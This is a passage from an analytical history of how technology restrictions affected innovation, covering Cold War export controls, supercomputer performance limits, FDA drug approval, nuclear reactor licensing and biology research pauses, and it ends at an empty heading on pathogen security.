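To get round the embargo, the Soviet Union had about a thousand KGB agents working to obtain foreign technology by the early 1980s. The CIA's deputy director said in 1982 that Soviet intelligence had obtained about three-quarters of the militarily significant Western technology in Soviet hands. A favourite method was to set up a bogus company in Western Europe, buy a computer and smuggle it to Moscow, according to Time's *Playing Computer Catch-Up*.

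In the most notorious breach, two established companies, Toshiba Machine of Japan and the Norwegian state arms company Kongsberg, sold computer-controlled milling machines to the Soviet Union in the early 1980s. The Norwegian paperwork described the goods as spare parts for a civilian plant, and the Japanese paperwork described them as older models that CoCom did not control. A Leningrad shipyard used the machines to make quieter submarine propellers, which American intelligence noticed in 1987. The United States then sanctioned both companies.

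Toshiba had turned down earlier Soviet approaches, but Lind and Mastanduno report that it changed its mind when it learned that French firms were selling similar equipment. Each member's restraint thus depended on its belief that competitors were also holding back. Members of Congress put the damage from the $17 million sale at $30 billion. Merton regards that figure as inflated because it rests on the assumption that the United States would have to replace its entire nuclear submarine fleet.

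### Western denial or Soviet organisation?

The Soviet lag could have arisen because the West denied Soviet engineers the machines, components and know-how they needed, or because Soviet institutions would have failed to keep up even with free access. In 1985 the CIA listed only internal causes. Central planners could not adjust quickly when a design changed, and factory managers gained little by taking risks. Secrecy left engineers ignorant of one another's work, much as compartmentalisation had in the Manhattan Project. Officials also worried that the spread of computers would weaken their control of information.

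Cases where the Soviet Union got everything it asked for help separate the two explanations. In 1976 a Japanese company handed over a complete factory in Yerevan for making plated-wire memory, which missile designers valued because it resisted radiation, along with enough documentation to build duplicates. The plant could make 120 million bits of memory a year, but in its first 18 months it made fewer than eight million, under 5 per cent of its capacity. The CIA attributed the shortfall to poor Soviet metals, not the Japanese equipment. The supplier itself stopped making plated-wire memory in 1976.

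Soviet organisations also made poor use of finished machines. Xerox sold the Soviet Union 4,000 photocopiers, yet a 1975 survey found that 85 per cent of design offices still copied drawings by hand on tracing paper. Galeev and Sastry found in Soviet archives that a truck factory, military plants, the state tourist agency and the Soviet Olympic Committee all pursued the same IBM computer.

The United States relaxed its controls in 1969 and tightened them about ten years later, but Levin, Hsu and Cho (2023) observe in *U.S. sensitive technology export controls toward China* that the gap between Soviet and American computing did not close in between. This is only weak evidence that the controls mattered little, because the gap also depended on American progress. The microprocessor appeared in 1971, and without easier access to Western technology the Soviet Union might have fallen even further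 behind. Stronger evidence is that the gap opened in the 1950s, when Soviet institutions showed little interest in buying abroad and Moscow restricted its own specialists' travel. The first Western computer to reach the country, a British Elliott 802, arrived only in 1959.

The best evidence that denying the Soviets technology mattered is the Pentagon's estimate that Soviet acquisitions had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years to 4–6. If that is right, a tighter embargo would have preserved more of the lead. The Pentagon was campaigning for tighter controls at the time, but the CIA also thought that imported factories could temporarily narrow particular gaps. In the study that Lind and Mastanduno treat as authoritative, Philip Hanson concluded that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military capabilities.

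A cleaner test would use difference-in-differences to compare the Soviet lag in controlled technologies with the lag in uncontrolled ones of similar complexity. If the controls were the main cause, the lag should have been larger in the controlled technologies and should have shrunk when the rules were relaxed. The surviving estimates are too rough for this calculation. But Hanson found that Soviet chemical plants still depended on foreign suppliers after importing Western equipment, which suggests that the problem extended well beyond computers.

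Western Europe's computer makers had access to American technology and still struggled to compete with American companies, even in their home markets. Access was not enough to produce a competitive industry, but it did let West European banks, laboratories and factories use American computers. Soviet organisation probably explains most of the Soviet lag in making computers, while the embargo did more to limit their use. A country better at absorbing foreign technology would have had more to lose from the embargo, but also a better chance of replacing what it could not buy.

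### The cost to American companies

In January 1987 a panel of the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, published an estimate that the controls had cost the United States $9.3 billion and 188,000 jobs in 1985. The panel included a former defence secretary and a former deputy director of the CIA. The economist William Finan calculated the figures in *Estimate of Direct Economic Costs Associated with U.S. National Security Controls*.

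| Component | Billions of dollars, 1985 |
|---|---|
| Lost exports to Western countries | 5.9 |
| Lost exports to communist countries | 1.4 |
| Administrative costs | 0.5 |
| Reduced research spending | 0.5 |
| Value of licences denied | 0.5 |
| Lost profits | 0.5 |
| Total | 9.3 |

Most of the estimated loss thus came from trade with friendly countries. American firms needed licences for many sales that their competitors could make freely, and buyers worried that Washington might later stop them from reselling the goods. According to *NAS panel calls for reform of US export controls*, 80 per cent of American exporters in one industry survey said they waited one to three months for approval.

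Finan began with analytic instruments, such as those in chemical laboratories. Washington had first loosened and then tightened its interpretation of CoCom's rules on these products, which made it possible to estimate the effect from trade data. The controls seemed to have cut exports by 7 to 12 per cent. Finan took 10 per cent and applied it to all goods sold under individual licences to CoCom countries other than Canada. For other Western countries he adjusted the rate using scores from interviews. He assumed half the rate for goods under bulk licences and a tenth of the rate for goods that needed no individual approval. He then multiplied the $7.3 billion in lost exports by 25,800 jobs per billion to estimate the jobs lost.

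The estimate therefore rests on one small industry and a series of judgements, and Finan called it an order-of-magnitude estimate. It also counts some dollars twice, since much of the lost profit and research money would have come out of the lost sales. But it leaves out several possible harms to innovation, including limits on sharing technical data and on foreign scientists in American industrial laboratories.

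A larger problem, shown in Elwell's later work, is that lost exports overstate the loss to the whole economy. When a company loses an export order, its workers and equipment usually make something else, though less profitably. Drawing on studies of other trade restrictions, Elwell put the loss to the economy at 5 to 35 per cent of lost exports. Applying that range to Finan's $7.3 billion gives about $0.4 billion to $2.6 billion. Slower innovation could add to the loss, but Elwell considered this far more uncertain.

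Finan estimated that the controls reduced industrial research spending by 1 to 2 per cent in the five high-technology sectors he covered. He calculated this by assuming that firms would have spent the usual 9.2 per cent of their lost revenue on research, and no one observed the cut itself. If the assumption is right, the controls did modest harm to American innovation.

Richard Perle, the assistant defence secretary who oversaw the controls, dismissed the report as the work of "largely interested parties", noting that the panel included executives from Hewlett-Packard and General Electric. The Pentagon estimated that the controls avoided $7.3 billion to $14.6 billion in extra American defence spending. It refused to give the panel the data behind this estimate, according to the Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds*. The panel accepted that national security justified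 some controls, and the National Academies' report warned that a purely quantitative comparison of costs and benefits was not feasible.

A second, more cautious panel found no good quantitative assessment of what the controls cost computer and microelectronics firms. Its report, the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991), judged the controls to be at most a secondary cause of those firms' decline against foreign competitors.

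### Drawing a line through a moving market

By the late 1980s many computers had become commodities that manufacturers in many countries could supply, which undermined broad controls on them, as Markoff (1988), in *U.S. Shift Urged On Export Rules For Technology*, reported. Governments wanted to free ordinary machines and still control those fit for designing nuclear weapons or breaking codes. In the 1990s they drew the line with a measure called composite theoretical performance, expressed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Exporters calculated it from a computer's design, without running a test program. Each processor received a score:

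TP = R × (1/3 + W/96)

Here R is the processor's maximum rate in millions of operations per second, and W is its word length, the number of bits it handles at once. The bracket equals 1 for a 64-bit processor and 2/3 for a 32-bit one. For a computer whose processors shared a memory, the exporter then combined the scores, starting with the highest:

CTP = TP(1) + 0.75 × [TP(2) + … + TP(n)]

The factor of 0.75 allowed for the way processors slow one another down when they work together. If each processor scores 600 MTOPS, a computer with four of them scores 600 + 0.75 × 1,800, or 1,950 MTOPS, and one with five scores 2,400. Under a limit of 2,000, only the five-processor computer needs a licence, although the buyer of a four-processor computer may be able to add another processor later.

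In 1996 the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers. Close allies could buy computers without a licence. For a group that included China, India and Russia, the limit was 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers and 7,000 for civilian ones. The government replaced both limits with a single one of 28,000 in 2000, then raised it to 85,000 in January 2001 and 190,000 a year later. The limit for civilian buyers thus rose 27-fold in six years, doubling about every 15 months.

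The US government had to keep raising the limits because ordinary processors kept exceeding them. The 1991 panel had already seen desktop workstations exceed a limit meant for supercomputers. In 1999 Apple ran an advertisement showing tanks surrounding a new Macintosh that was powerful enough to count as a controlled computer. James Lewis of CEPA, a Washington think tank, points out that buyers could also get around the limits by linking weaker machines or chips.

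Critics thought the limits were already too loose. At a U.S. Senate hearing soon after the 1996 change, a speaker counted five American supercomputers in Russia's nuclear weapons laboratories and 46 in China. A fixed limit eventually blocks the sale of office computers. But a limit that rises with the market lets the target country buy machines that were supercomputers a few years earlier, so at best it keeps that country a few years behind. In 2006 the United States adopted a new formula for measuring performance that gave more weight to the processors typical of supercomputers. Its controls on AI chips from 2022 also relied on performance limits.

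### India's PARAM

In the 1980s India asked to buy a powerful supercomputer from Cray, the leading American manufacturer. The US government feared that India would use it to design nuclear weapons and missiles, so it refused the model India wanted and allowed the sale of a smaller one for weather forecasting. In 1988 the Indian government founded the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing and gave it three years to build the country's own supercomputer. The centre unveiled PARAM 8000 in 1991.

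PARAM was an example of induced substitution, but only for the finished machine. Its designers linked many transputers, British processors made for working in parallel, and later models used American ones. The United States had refused a computer whose main components India could buy elsewhere, so the refusal did not exploit a chokepoint. Engineers in Bangalore had already built a small parallel machine called Flosolver in 1986, so the refusal did not start Indian work on parallel computing, but it did bring that work money, a deadline and political support. India still had no processor industry of its own, and scientists had to rewrite programs designed for a Cray before PARAM could run them efficiently.

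### Tianhe-2 and TaihuLight

China went further and replaced the processors too. In June 2013 Tianhe-2, designed by the National University of Defense Technology, became the world's fastest supercomputer on the standard ranking test. It ran at 33.9 petaflops (quadrillion calculations a second), using 32,000 Intel Xeon processors and 48,000 Intel Xeon Phi accelerators, chips that speed up heavy calculation. The university planned to raise the machine's theoretical peak to about 100 petaflops with newer Intel chips.

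In August 2014 the Commerce Department told Intel that it needed a licence to supply these chips. Intel applied, and the department refused. In February 2015 the department added the university and three Chinese supercomputing centres to the Entity List, a register of organisations to which American sales require a licence. It said it believed the university's machines were being used in "nuclear explosive activities". The press reported the refusal that April.

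Fourteen months later China unveiled Sunway TaihuLight, which ran at 93 petaflops on 40,960 Chinese-designed processors. The refusal did not cause the Sunway programme, which began much earlier. Its first processors date from 2006, and in 2011 a supercomputer in Jinan ran on about 8,700 Sunway chips. TaihuLight also came from a different organisation from Tianhe-2. It was finished only 22 months after the notice to Intel, and developing a new processor and installing 40,960 of them would have taken several years. The refusal may have brought extra money or urgency in the final stages, but no public budget or design schedule shows that it did. Earlier American controls might still have encouraged China to start the programme, as Lewis argues for its chip industry as a whole.

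The effect on Tianhe-2 is clearer. Its designers replaced the Xeon Phis with a Chinese accelerator, the Matrix-2000, and the upgraded machine appeared on the ranking at 61 petaflops in 2018, about three years after the planned upgrade. They had publicly shown the accelerator in July 2015, so work on it had probably begun before the refusal. The upgraded machine kept its Intel Xeon main processors. The refusal seems to have delayed the upgrade and hastened the use of a Chinese substitute for one of the machine's two main types of chip.

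The Chinese substitutes fell short of Intel's chips in some respects. On a test that depends heavily on moving data in and out of memory, as much scientific work does, TaihuLight reached 0.37 petaflops in 2016, against 0.58 for the original Tianhe-2. Lind and Mastanduno report that the defence university continued to obtain Xeons despite the ban. They quote the analyst Gregory Allen, who judged the ban "completely ineffective" at stopping indirect sales through shell companies. Intel lost a large order, but it was small relative to the company's 2015 revenue of about $55 billion.

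## 1962 to the present: approval before use, for drugs and nuclear reactors

Controls on computer exports left American companies free to sell at home, but approval rules require a company to satisfy a regulator before it can sell or operate its product even there. American reactor builders have needed licences since 1954, drug companies have had to prove since 1962 that their products work, and a bill before Congress in late 2026 would require approval for advanced AI models. Such rules burden companies with extra tests, longer waits and the risk of refusal, but do not hand customers to foreign competitors as export controls can.

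### The 1962 drug amendments

A 1938 law required drug companies to send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that a new drug was safe. A company could usually start selling the drug after 60 days if the agency did not object. Companies could also give doctors unapproved drugs for "investigational" use, with almost no supervision.

Thalidomide reached Americans through that gap. The sedative caused limb deformities in more than 10,000 children abroad, according to Asimov Press' *Why the FDA Is Slow to Remove Drugs*. It never went on sale in the United States because Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, thought the evidence inadequate and refused to approve the drug. But doctors had received over 2.5 million experimental tablets, and about 20,000 patients took them, according to Seidman's *The Politics of Policy Analysis* (1977). Ten babies whose mothers took the tablets early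 in pregnancy were born with deformities.

Congress responded in October 1962 with the Kefauver-Harris amendments. A manufacturer now had to supply "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies that a drug had the effects claimed for it. It also had to submit a plan before testing the drug on people, and the FDA could stop the trial. A drug was no longer approved automatically if the agency did not object. Applications grew much longer. Parke-Davis submitted 430 pages for one drug in 1958 and about 72,000 for the anaesthetic ketamine ten years later.

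### Peltzman's estimate

New chemical entities are drugs whose active compound no company has sold before. Their number fell from an average of 41.5 a year in 1951–62 to 16.1 in 1963–70. But it had already dropped from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed, so comparing the two periods proves little. The economist Sam Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, therefore estimated how many drugs companies would have launched without the law:

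n(t) = a + bX(t−2) + cP(t−2) − kN(t−1) + u(t)

Here n is the number of new entities in year t. X and P are the logarithms of prescriptions sold and of spending on doctors' services. Both are averaged over three years centred on t−2, because a drug then took about two years to develop. N is the number of entities introduced since 1945, and u is the error term. Companies launch drugs to close the gap between the number the market will support and the number already on it. The estimate of k, 0.67, implies that they closed two-thirds of this gap each year.

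Peltzman fitted the equation to the years 1948–62, and it reproduced the slump before the law. When he projected it past 1962, it predicted about 41 new chemical entities a year, 25 more than companies launched. He attributed the entire shortfall to the law.

He valued the missing drugs by what buyers had been willing to pay for new ones, and put the loss at $300 million to $400 million a year. Weaker price competition cost another $50 million. These losses were partly offset because patients wasted $100 million to $150 million less on ineffective drugs. That saving was less than half as large if doctors would have learned to stop prescribing those drugs anyway. The net loss was equivalent to a tax of 5 to 10 per cent on the country's $5 billion drug bill.

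Peltzman also argued that the law, like an arbitrary quota, had kept out good drugs as readily as bad ones, but his own figures leave room for doubt. Using ratings by American Medical Association experts, he classed 16 of the 80 new entities from 1960–62 as ineffective, inferior to another drug or no better than a cheaper one, compared with 9 of the 94 from 1964–70, so the share fell by about half. Peltzman discounted the change because a difference that large would arise by chance about 7 per cent of the time, above the customary limit of 5 per cent. That is weak grounds for concluding that the FDA's reviewers added nothing. His estimate of a net loss does not depend on that conclusion, however, because he calculated that the waste on such drugs before the law was smaller than the benefits lost under it.

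### Britain as a comparison

The weakest step is attributing the whole shortfall to the law, because the equation doesn't account for changes in science. Chemists may have been running out of easy discoveries. Thalidomide might have made companies and doctors more cautious without any new law, and better safety tests would have raised costs anyway. *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, 1978) compares the United States with Britain to try to remove these influences, which should have been present in both countries. Britain introduced safety reviews in 1963 but did not require proof of efficacy until 1971. The table shows how many new entities each country discovered and introduced per million dollars of earlier research spending, in 1963 prices.

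| Period | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | 0.232 | 0.408 |
| 1962–66 | 0.054 | 0.232 |
| 1966–70 | 0.039 | 0.144 |
| 1970–74 | 0.029 | 0.061 |

By 1966–70, productivity had fallen about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. Had it fallen at the British rate in the United States, the American figure would have been 0.082 instead of 0.039. The law therefore seems to have roughly doubled the research cost of each new drug. In regressions using different development times and measures of regulation, the estimated increase ranged from 1.8-fold to 2.3-fold.

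Grabowski and colleagues regard a doubling as the minimum because regulation probably caused part of the British decline too. British companies also developed drugs for the American market, and Britain had tightened its own rules somewhat. But the British baseline covers only two years, and some of the regressions count all of 1962 as a year under the new law, although President Kennedy signed it in October, after the slump. A doubling therefore looks more like a central estimate than a minimum. Britain's later experience is consistent with that estimate. From 1966–70 to 1970–74, as Britain's efficacy rule took effect, British productivity fell by 58 per cent and American productivity by 26 per cent, though companies had begun developing many of those drugs before the rule.

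After 1962 a growing share of the drugs discovered in American laboratories went on sale in Britain first, or only there, and by the 1970s American companies were doing much more of their research abroad. Research also shifted toward drugs with larger markets. Peltzman found that the average category in which companies launched important new drugs had grown from 1.8 to 3.5 per cent of all prescriptions, presumably because a larger market could better repay the fixed cost of trials. *Orphans in the Market* traces the idea of "orphan" drugs, treatments that companies neglect because too few patients need them, to the years after the amendments. Congress created incentives for such drugs in 1983.

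### The case for requiring proof

At Senate hearings in 1973, the FDA replied that the number of important new drugs had not fallen. Experts did not agree on which drugs were important, but sales figures are hard to reconcile with the agency's claim. New chemical entities from 1957–61 had sales equal to 20 per cent of the American prescription market, while those from 1967–71 had sales equal to only 5.5 per cent.

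The pharmacologist William Wardell compared the drugs available in Britain and the United States and concluded that Britain had gained more from getting effective drugs sooner than it had lost through side effects. The FDA approved no new cardiovascular drugs between 1968 and 1972. Agency staff told Seidman that one sceptical official had the power to block them. After managers removed some of the bottlenecks, Wardell testified in 1974 that the FDA had improved markedly. Some of the delay thus came from the way the agency worked rather than from its high standard of proof. Delay also sometimes protected patients. Critics had complained that practolol, a heart drug, was unavailable in America, but it damaged some British patients' eyes, and its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s.

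Thalidomide is a weak argument for the efficacy rule. Kelsey blocked the drug under the old law, and the Cato Institute's *Two Thalidomide Disasters* quotes drug researchers who think the tests required after 1962 would not have detected the danger. The rules on human trials are easier to defend, because most Americans who took the drug got it through casual experiments.

Applying the efficacy rule to older drugs produced better evidence for it. The FDA had outside experts review more than 3,400 products that it had approved for safety alone between 1938 and 1962, according to the FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)*. It eventually judged about a third of the drugs from those years ineffective. That share is higher than Peltzman's, partly because he left out combinations of older drugs, which experts often criticised. The FDA also counted drugs as ineffective if they lacked substantial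 evidence of efficacy, so some of them may have worked.

Having to prove that a drug works can benefit its manufacturer. Patients do not choose prescription drugs, doctors do not pay for them, and both rely heavily on the manufacturer for information. Katz (2007), in *Pharmaceutical Lemons*, argues that FDA approval certifies quality in a way private companies could not easily match, and so may encourage innovation. Suppose that half of new drugs are worth $100 to a patient and half are worth nothing. Buyers who can't tell them apart will pay at most $50 for either. Once a regulator certifies the good ones, they can sell for up to $100, so even if proof costs $30 per patient, the inventor of an effective drug can earn up to $20 more per patient than without certification. Nobody has measured how far this effect offsets the cost of trials. The comparison with Britain captures little of it,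 because it measures the number of drugs per research dollar and not the value of each drug.

### First entrants and small firms

Approval can also change which company takes the risk of going first. Ariel Stern (2017), in *Innovation under regulatory uncertainty*, studied high-risk medical devices, which also need FDA approval. The first company to seek approval for a new type of device waited 7.2 months (34 per cent) longer than later entrants. Stern estimates that such a delay costs more than 7 per cent of the total cost of bringing a device to market. Earlier studies of drugs had found instead that the first entrant had a regulatory advantage.

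The novelty of the technology explained little of the wait for approval of medical devices. Approval became faster once the FDA published objective guidelines on what evidence it wanted, which suggests that the regulator's uncertainty caused part of the first company's delay. Small firms, which are least able to withstand a long wait, were less likely to be first. Clearer guidelines could therefore reduce the burden on them without lowering safety standards.

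Lowering the standard has worked in some cases. Rogers, in *Regulating the Innovators*, found that deregulating types of medical device increased the number and quality of new technologies, especially from smaller and less experienced firms, with no rise in severe adverse events. But *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* compares American rules with looser European ones and finds that the American testing requirements were close to the level that maximised the combined benefit to buyers and sellers. The two results can both be right, because the FDA tends to deregulate devices it already understands, and regulators learn the least from testing those further.

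### Reactor costs before and after Three Mile Island

A reactor builder spends far more money before final approval than a drug developer does. In the 1960s and 1970s, American utilities needed a permit to start construction and a separate licence to operate. The regulator could change its requirements in between, which could force a utility to redesign a half-built plant.

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tightened its rules. According to Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, plants completed in the 1960s had taken 40 to 60 months to build. Those under construction at the time of the accident typically took about three times as long, and the most expensive cost nearly $11,000 per kilowatt of capacity, compared with roughly $1,000 in the 1960s.

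Costs were already rising before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) covers 349 reactors in seven countries. Among the American reactors begun between 1967 and 1972 and finished before the accident, the cost rose from $600–900 per kilowatt to $1,800–2,500. Comparing plants finished before and after 1979 also exaggerates the accident's effect, because plants already late and over budget were more likely to be unfinished when it happened.

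Other countries licensed reactors too, and in most of them costs did not rise as fast. Costs rose less in France and fell in South Korea. Lovering and colleagues conclude that nuclear technology has no inherent tendency to become more expensive. Licensing by itself does not seem to explain the American increase either, though the way the United States licensed reactors might.

Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, object that the study uses data selectively and overlooks problems with the French figures. They also criticise its use of "overnight" cost, which excludes interest during construction. If a utility spends $4 billion evenly over five years and borrows at 8 per cent, the plant costs about $4.9 billion by the time it opens. If the same spending takes 12 years, the plant costs about $6.6 billion, though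 its overnight cost is the same. Since regulation raises costs partly by causing delay, overnight figures leave out some of its effect.

### Regulation, labour, design and demand

Labour accounted for much of the increase in the cost of American nuclear plants. From 1976 to 1988 labour costs rose by 18.7 per cent a year and materials costs by 7.7 per cent, while general inflation was 5.5 per cent, according to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. At those rates, labour costs rose nearly eightfold and materials costs about 2.4-fold. Over half the labour bill went to engineers, supervisors, quality inspectors and other professionals.

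*Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) breaks down the rise in the cost of building nuclear plants. "Soft" costs outside the reactor hardware, such as supervision, contributed over half of the rise between 1976 and 1987. Later plants of a standard design cost more than the first, even though experience should have made them cheaper. The cost of the containment building, the thick shell around the reactor, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explain only part of that increase. At recent plants, worker productivity has been as low as a thirteenth of what the industry expected.

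These categories do not isolate the effect of regulation. An inspector's wages count as labour even if the utility employs the inspector because of a safety rule. A crew waiting for a revised drawing looks unproductive, whether the revision resulted from a new rule, a design that did not suit the site or mismanagement. Regulation was clearly a substantial cause of higher American costs, especially for plants that were half-built when the rules changed. Poor productivity and designs that adapted badly to each site were also substantial causes, but the studies do not support assigning a percentage to each.

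Slower growth in demand did more to end new orders. American electricity use had grown by about 7 per cent a year before the 1973 oil crisis and grew at less than half that rate for the rest of the decade. Utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978, many of them before Three Mile Island.

### Licensing reform up to 2026

In 1989 the NRC introduced a combined licence to build and operate a plant, which settled most safety questions before construction. Congress ordered further changes in 2019 and 2024. In May 2025 President Trump's Executive Order 14300 gave the NRC nine months to propose a revision of its rules and 18 months to finish it, according to Mondaq's *Ordering The Reform Of The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (Trump EO Tracker)*.

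In March 2026, the commission approved its main new rule for advanced reactors, which is voluntary. According to Campbell (2026), in *Navigating Nuclear*, it lets applicants propose their own safety measures and relies much more on calculating the probability of accidents. It also drops an earlier proposal that operators keep public radiation doses "as low as is reasonably achievable". A rule on environmental reviews took effect in May. It divides the effects of a new reactor into 119 issues and lets a qualifying applicant rely on general findings for 100 of them, according to National Law Review's *NRC's Generic Environmental Impact Statement Streamlines Environmental Review for New Nuclear Projects* (2026).

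In October the NRC agreed to accept test data from the energy and defence departments' demonstration reactors. Applicants must still show how a commercial plant differs from the demonstration reactor, according to ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data*. New limits on the length of contested licensing hearings apply to cases announced from 3 December 2026.

Opponents of the October rule feared it would weaken independent review, but the commission denied that it would. The NRC is also losing experienced staff, and the White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 more posts, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data*. With fewer reviewers, the commission could find it harder to examine applications thoroughly and still meet its deadlines.

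No commercial plant has yet gone through the new system from application to operation, so its effect on costs is unknown. The 1989 reform gives some reason for caution. Utilities never built several of the reactors for which the NRC issued combined licences, because gas was cheap and construction costs were high. They have completed only two reactors under such licences, both at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. The NRC licensed both in 2012, and they opened in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late.

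## 1974 to the present: pauses, funding limits and security rules in biology

Unlike the approval rules for drugs and reactors, several restrictions in biology have applied to the experiments themselves. They have stopped experiments, withdrawn public money or limited who may handle a pathogen. Researchers have tried to measure how much two of these restrictions, on stem cells and on dangerous pathogens, hindered research. There is much less evidence of how much research was hindered by the most famous restriction, a pause on genetic engineering that some people cite as a model for pacing AI development.

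### The recombinant DNA pause

Recombinant DNA is made by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. In 1973 Stanley Cohen of Stanford University, Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, and their colleagues put such DNA into bacteria, which copied it as they multiplied. The method could potentially produce unlimited copies of almost any gene. It also worried biologists, because the bacterium they used, *E. coli*, lives in the human gut, and nobody knew what would happen if a strain carrying genes from a tumour virus escaped.

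In July 1974 a committee chaired by the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists worldwide to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxin-making abilities that they did not have in nature. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could reproduce in bacteria. The request had no legal force, but scientists seem to have complied.

The pause lasted seven months, until about 140 people met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, in February 1975. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) reported in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* that the participants wanted most of the work to go ahead with safeguards. The safeguards would be strict at first and change as scientists learned more about the risks. The participants thought a few experiments were too dangerous for any existing laboratory.

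The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned this plan into detailed guidelines in June 1976. They set four levels of physical containment.

| Level | Laboratory |
|---|---|
| P1 | Ordinary open bench and standard hygiene |
| P2 | Limited access, with safety cabinets for steps that release fine droplets |
| P3 | Controlled entry, inward airflow and safety cabinets for most work |
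| P4 | Isolated area with airlocks, showers and sealed cabinets |

The guidelines also graded the bacteria. EK1 meant the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli*, which survives poorly in the gut. EK2 meant a strain so weakened that no more than one cell in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory, and EK3 meant that animal tests had confirmed this. A stronger physical barrier could make up for a weaker biological one, and vice versa. For example, a researcher copying unsorted primate DNA could use P4 with EK2 or P3 with EK3.

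For some scientists, the delay lasted well beyond Asilomar. The NIH did not certify the first EK2 strain until late 1976, so experiments that required one had to wait. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, also held up P3 and P4 work at Harvard and MIT from July 1976 until February 1977.

The race to produce human insulin in bacteria shows how the rules affected the direction of research as well as its speed. A team in San Francisco destroyed some of its early results in 1977 because it had used a carrier for the DNA before the NIH certified it. A Harvard team needed a P4 laboratory to work with the natural human gene, so it flew to a British military site in 1978, but returned without the gene. Genentech, which Boyer had co-founded in 1976, worked with academic partners to build the gene from chemicals. The guidelines restricted synthetic DNA less. Genentech announced its success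 in September 1978, and in 1982 the FDA approved the insulin, the first drug produced with recombinant DNA.

The NIH began relaxing its guidelines on recombinant DNA research at the end of 1978, after tests suggested that the dangers were smaller than scientists had feared. By the early 1980s most experiments needed only P1, the lowest level of physical containment, or were exempt. The guidelines bound only institutions that received federal research money, although companies generally said they would follow them.

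Nobody can estimate the pause's effect on innovation as Gross did for wartime secrecy orders, because laboratories in all the leading countries stopped together and left no comparison group. A new industry grew up under the rules, but its first products might have arrived a year or two sooner without them.

### Federal money for embryonic stem cells

In 1998 James Thomson of the University of Wisconsin isolated human embryonic stem cells, which come from early embryos and can develop into any type of cell in the body. A company had paid for some of his work because Congress had barred federal funding of research that destroyed embryos. The Clinton administration prepared to fund research on cells that others had extracted. In August 2001 President Bush allowed such funding, but only for cell lines that already existed.

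The policy gave scientists their first clear route to federal money but limited how they could use it. They could still work on newer lines with private or state money, but only in laboratories separate from their federally funded ones. Mouse cells had contaminated most of the older lines, which made them poorly suited to treatments.

Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, measured the effect on follow-on research. They took 16 important papers on human embryonic stem cells, which an NIH report had identified just before the decision, and counted the American and foreign papers that cited them each year. For comparison they did the same with papers on RNA interference, a way of silencing genes. American scientists had also made a breakthrough in that field in 1998, and it was equally fashionable, but it did not depend on embryos. Before 2001 the American share of citations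 was similar in the two fields. In simplified form, the measure is:

Relative US output = (US ÷ foreign citations to stem cell papers) ÷ (US ÷ foreign citations to RNA papers)

Furman and colleagues compared American and foreign citations to the stem cell work, using citations to the RNA work as a baseline. They estimated that American citations fell short by about 51 per cent in 2001 and 59 per cent in 2002–03. A 59 per cent shortfall means that if American and foreign papers cited the RNA work equally often, there would be 41 American citations to the stem cell work for every 100 foreign ones. The shortfall averaged 29 per cent in 2004–07, and by 2007 it was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

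The early part of this fall is hard to attribute to the August decision. Furman and colleagues assume that a project takes six months to a year to reach publication, so work on most papers published in 2001 began before the decision. They attribute that year's fall to uncertainty after the disputed presidential election, when the new administration put grant proposals on hold. But on the same assumption, work on many of those papers also began before the election, so something else probably contributed.

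The results also depend on the comparison group. They were similar when Furman and colleagues compared the stem cell papers with others from the same journals. When they used research on adult and animal stem cells instead, American work on human embryonic cells fell significantly further behind only in 2002–03. They distrust this comparison because scientists could easily move between the two fields. But if Americans had moved from embryonic cells to the other kinds, that should have widened the apparent gap between the fields. Either the policy also discouraged related work, or the United States was losing ground in stem cell research for other reasons.

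The measure also cannot distinguish a loss of American research from faster growth abroad, and Britain, Israel and several Asian countries were increasing their support at the time. The estimates are good evidence that the United States lost ground in the field for several years, but they do not show that worldwide research output was 59 per cent lower.

American scientists recovered partly by finding other money. Harvard founded a stem cell institute in 2004, and donors had given it about $50 million by 2006. The average fall was about 33 per cent at the 25 leading research universities and 46 per cent at other American institutions. The leading universities almost fully recovered after 2003, but the others never quite did. Papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues fell sharply only in 2001, while the decline in papers by Americans alone lasted longer.

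The Scientist's *Stem Cell Research's Reversal of Fortune* argues that the federal limit increased total funding by prompting states, companies and philanthropists to contribute. California's voters approved $3 billion in 2004, but no state paid for research projects until New Jersey did in December 2005. The recovery had already begun by then, so state money cannot explain how it started. Private donors are a better explanation, and they favoured universities that were already rich.

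The policy may also have encouraged scientists to look for substitutes for embryos. The most important substitute, adult cells reprogrammed to behave like embryonic ones, came from Kyoto in 2006, so the American limit did little to bring it about.

### Security rules for dangerous pathogens

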